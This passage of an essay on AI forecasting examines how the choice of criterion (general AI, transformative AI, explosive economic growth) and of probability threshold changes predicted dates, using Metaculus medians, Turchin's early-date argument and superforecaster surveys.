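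To make the idea more precise, forecasters could estimate the probability of disaster twice, once assuming governments do nothing more and once assuming they make the greatest effort that is politically possible. If the estimates today are 30 and 10 percent, government action could still reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. The point of no return could be the date when this gap falls below 2 points. That gives a scale and a threshold, but the estimates would still be opinions.

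### Planning for the earliest date

After choosing which event to forecast, planners must still decide which part of the forecast to plan around. Most reports of AI forecasts give the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, argues that this is the wrong date for safety. An engineer needs to know how soon a bridge could collapse, not when the chance that it has collapsed reaches 50 percent. If safety research is ready only at the median date, there is a 50 percent chance that dangerous AI will arrive first.

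Turchin suggested planning for the date by which the probability reaches 5 percent. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) used 10 percent instead. The choice of threshold greatly changes the forecast date. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year at first, so it reached 5 percent in about 2022 and would have reached 10 percent around 2025 or 2026. Hadshar reports that the survey's median was 2061.

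Turchin also changes the event being forecast to the arrival of "dangerous AI", which he defines as any AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, even if it would fail a Turing test. A system with no aims of its own that only answered questions would qualify if it told reckless people how to build a nuclear weapon from easily available parts. He adds that better tools, such as machines for making DNA, reduce the intelligence needed to cause a catastrophe. Dangerous AI could therefore arrive before general AI, even if AI progress were slower than expected.

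This is a good argument against planning only for the median, but planning only for the earliest date would rule out research that takes fifteen years, which would be valuable if AI took thirty. Turchin himself warns that rushed attempts to ban AI would probably fail and damage longer-term work. It makes more sense to spread effort across the possible dates, with extra weight on the early ones because so few people prepare for them.

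An earliest date is also very hard to prove wrong, because when a good forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening by a certain date, that date should pass without the event nine times in ten. In his 2021 update, Turchin acknowledged that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had failed, and stressed that his "before 2030" was not a prediction of when AI would arrive. His estimate also relies partly on extending hyperbolic growth curves, the method that failed for world population, though the case for preparing early doesn't depend on them.

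### What current forecasts measure

Metaculus forecasts show how much the criterion matters. The first two dates and the extinction figure below are from Metaculus in mid-2026. Longterm Wiki recorded the other two dates on 26 February 2026.

| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| General AI | November 2030 |
| Transformative AI | May 2040 |
| World output exceeds 130% of any earlier year's | October 2059 |
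| Human extinction within five years of general AI | 1% chance |

The dates span 32 years, and by the last criterion the singularity will probably not happen at all.

Metaculus uses an unusually specific definition of general AI. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also have robotic skills and do well on both the MMLU exam and APPS, a set of programming problems. An AI that could solve the Navier–Stokes problem but not handle physical objects would therefore fail. Weakly general AI has to pass an easier set of tests.

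Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for general AI. The robotics requirement for general AI may explain this order, since superintelligence could arrive before a robot with the required dexterity. The comparison is rough because medians don't strictly add up this way and different people answered each question.

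"Transformative AI" has several definitions. Turchin quotes Holden Karnofsky, who defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kokotajlo quotes Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Software could meet Cotra's definition while actual growth stayed at 3 percent, because businesses might not adopt it. In a survey that Hadshar describes, the term meant that world output in some year exceeded 115 percent of its previous peak. If people answer with different definitions in mind, the average of their answers doesn't forecast any one event.

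Forecasts with different criteria can move in opposite directions. The estimate for the question that Aldred and Barnett (2023) ask in *When will we have transformative AI?* moved from February 2044, when 164 people had answered, to May 2040, when 169 had. Between the same two readings, the estimated date for 30 percent growth moved from December 2055 to October 2059. Few people had joined by the second reading, so neither change is strong evidence, but a newspaper could have reported that the singularity was getting closer or further away, depending on which forecast it used.

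#### How soon growth would follow

The forecast gap between general AI and explosive growth is long partly because different groups of people answered the questions. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected world output to rise 25 percent above its previous peak about four years after general AI. If general AI arrives in November 2030, that would be late 2034, a quarter of a century before the date forecast for 30 percent growth. The slightly higher threshold can't explain such a large difference. Only 66 people answered the question about the four-year gap and 114 answered the one about 30 percent growth, compared with 1,900 for general AI.

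Another forecast is for growth of 7.4 percent a year five years after general AI. The forecast question doesn't specify whether this is the average over the five years or the rate in the fifth. An average of 7.4 percent could include a final year of about 25 percent, but a fifth-year rate of 7.4 percent would contradict the four-year estimate.

Forecasters are also unsure which would come first. They gave a 25 percent chance that output would pass the 25 percent threshold more than a year before general AI. Growth might also never follow. An earlier reading of Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) showed a 58 percent chance of a year with at least 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. If human-level AI counts as the singularity, the growth criterion would still give a false negative 15 years later in about two cases out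 of five.

#### Dates from models

Model forecasts depend on the criterion in the same way. In David Roodman's model, world output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Kokotajlo calculates that the same model reaches Cotra's tenfold growth in 2037, and the ten-year difference comes entirely from the choice of threshold.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's range for *AI 2027*, late 2027 to mid-2029 at its measured pace, covers yet another event, the move from automated coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo also argued in a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. Because "could" doesn't specify a probability, that date is closer to Turchin's kind of forecast than to a median.

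### Disagreement about the world or the definition

Comparing answers to the same question shows whether two forecasts disagree about the world. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both groups used the same criterion, so the 14-year gap is a real disagreement.

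Forecasts on the same question have also changed since then. The Metaculus median for general AI was 2040 in October 2022 and is now about nine years earlier. The median for weakly general AI has moved much less, from 2028 to September 2027. Hadshar ranks the tournament's test between the two in difficulty, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably now expect AI to pass it between 2027 and 2030, some thirty years before the superforecasters' date.

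The superforecasters' answers to different questions show how the definition affects the forecast. They thought it about as likely as not that AI would pass the tournament's test by 2060. In the survey soon afterwards, they gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. They gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by 15 percent in some year by then. Most of them evidently thought that AI could pass the test without replacing workers or causing a boom.

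Some of the difference comes from inconsistent answers. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance of that 15 percent growth by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. When answers to one question vary this much, small differences between answers to two questions mean little.

Two people who name different dates for the singularity can find out what they disagree about by trying to write a bet. Suppose one says 2030, meaning general AI, and the other says 2059, meaning 30 percent growth. If they agree on when each event will happen, they have nothing to bet on. If the second person doesn't expect general AI until 2050, they can bet on whether it arrives by 2035.

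Christiano and Kokotajlo define a slow takeoff differently, which they could resolve by using two terms. They also have a substantive disagreement about whether the economy is likely to speed up before people lose control of the outcome.
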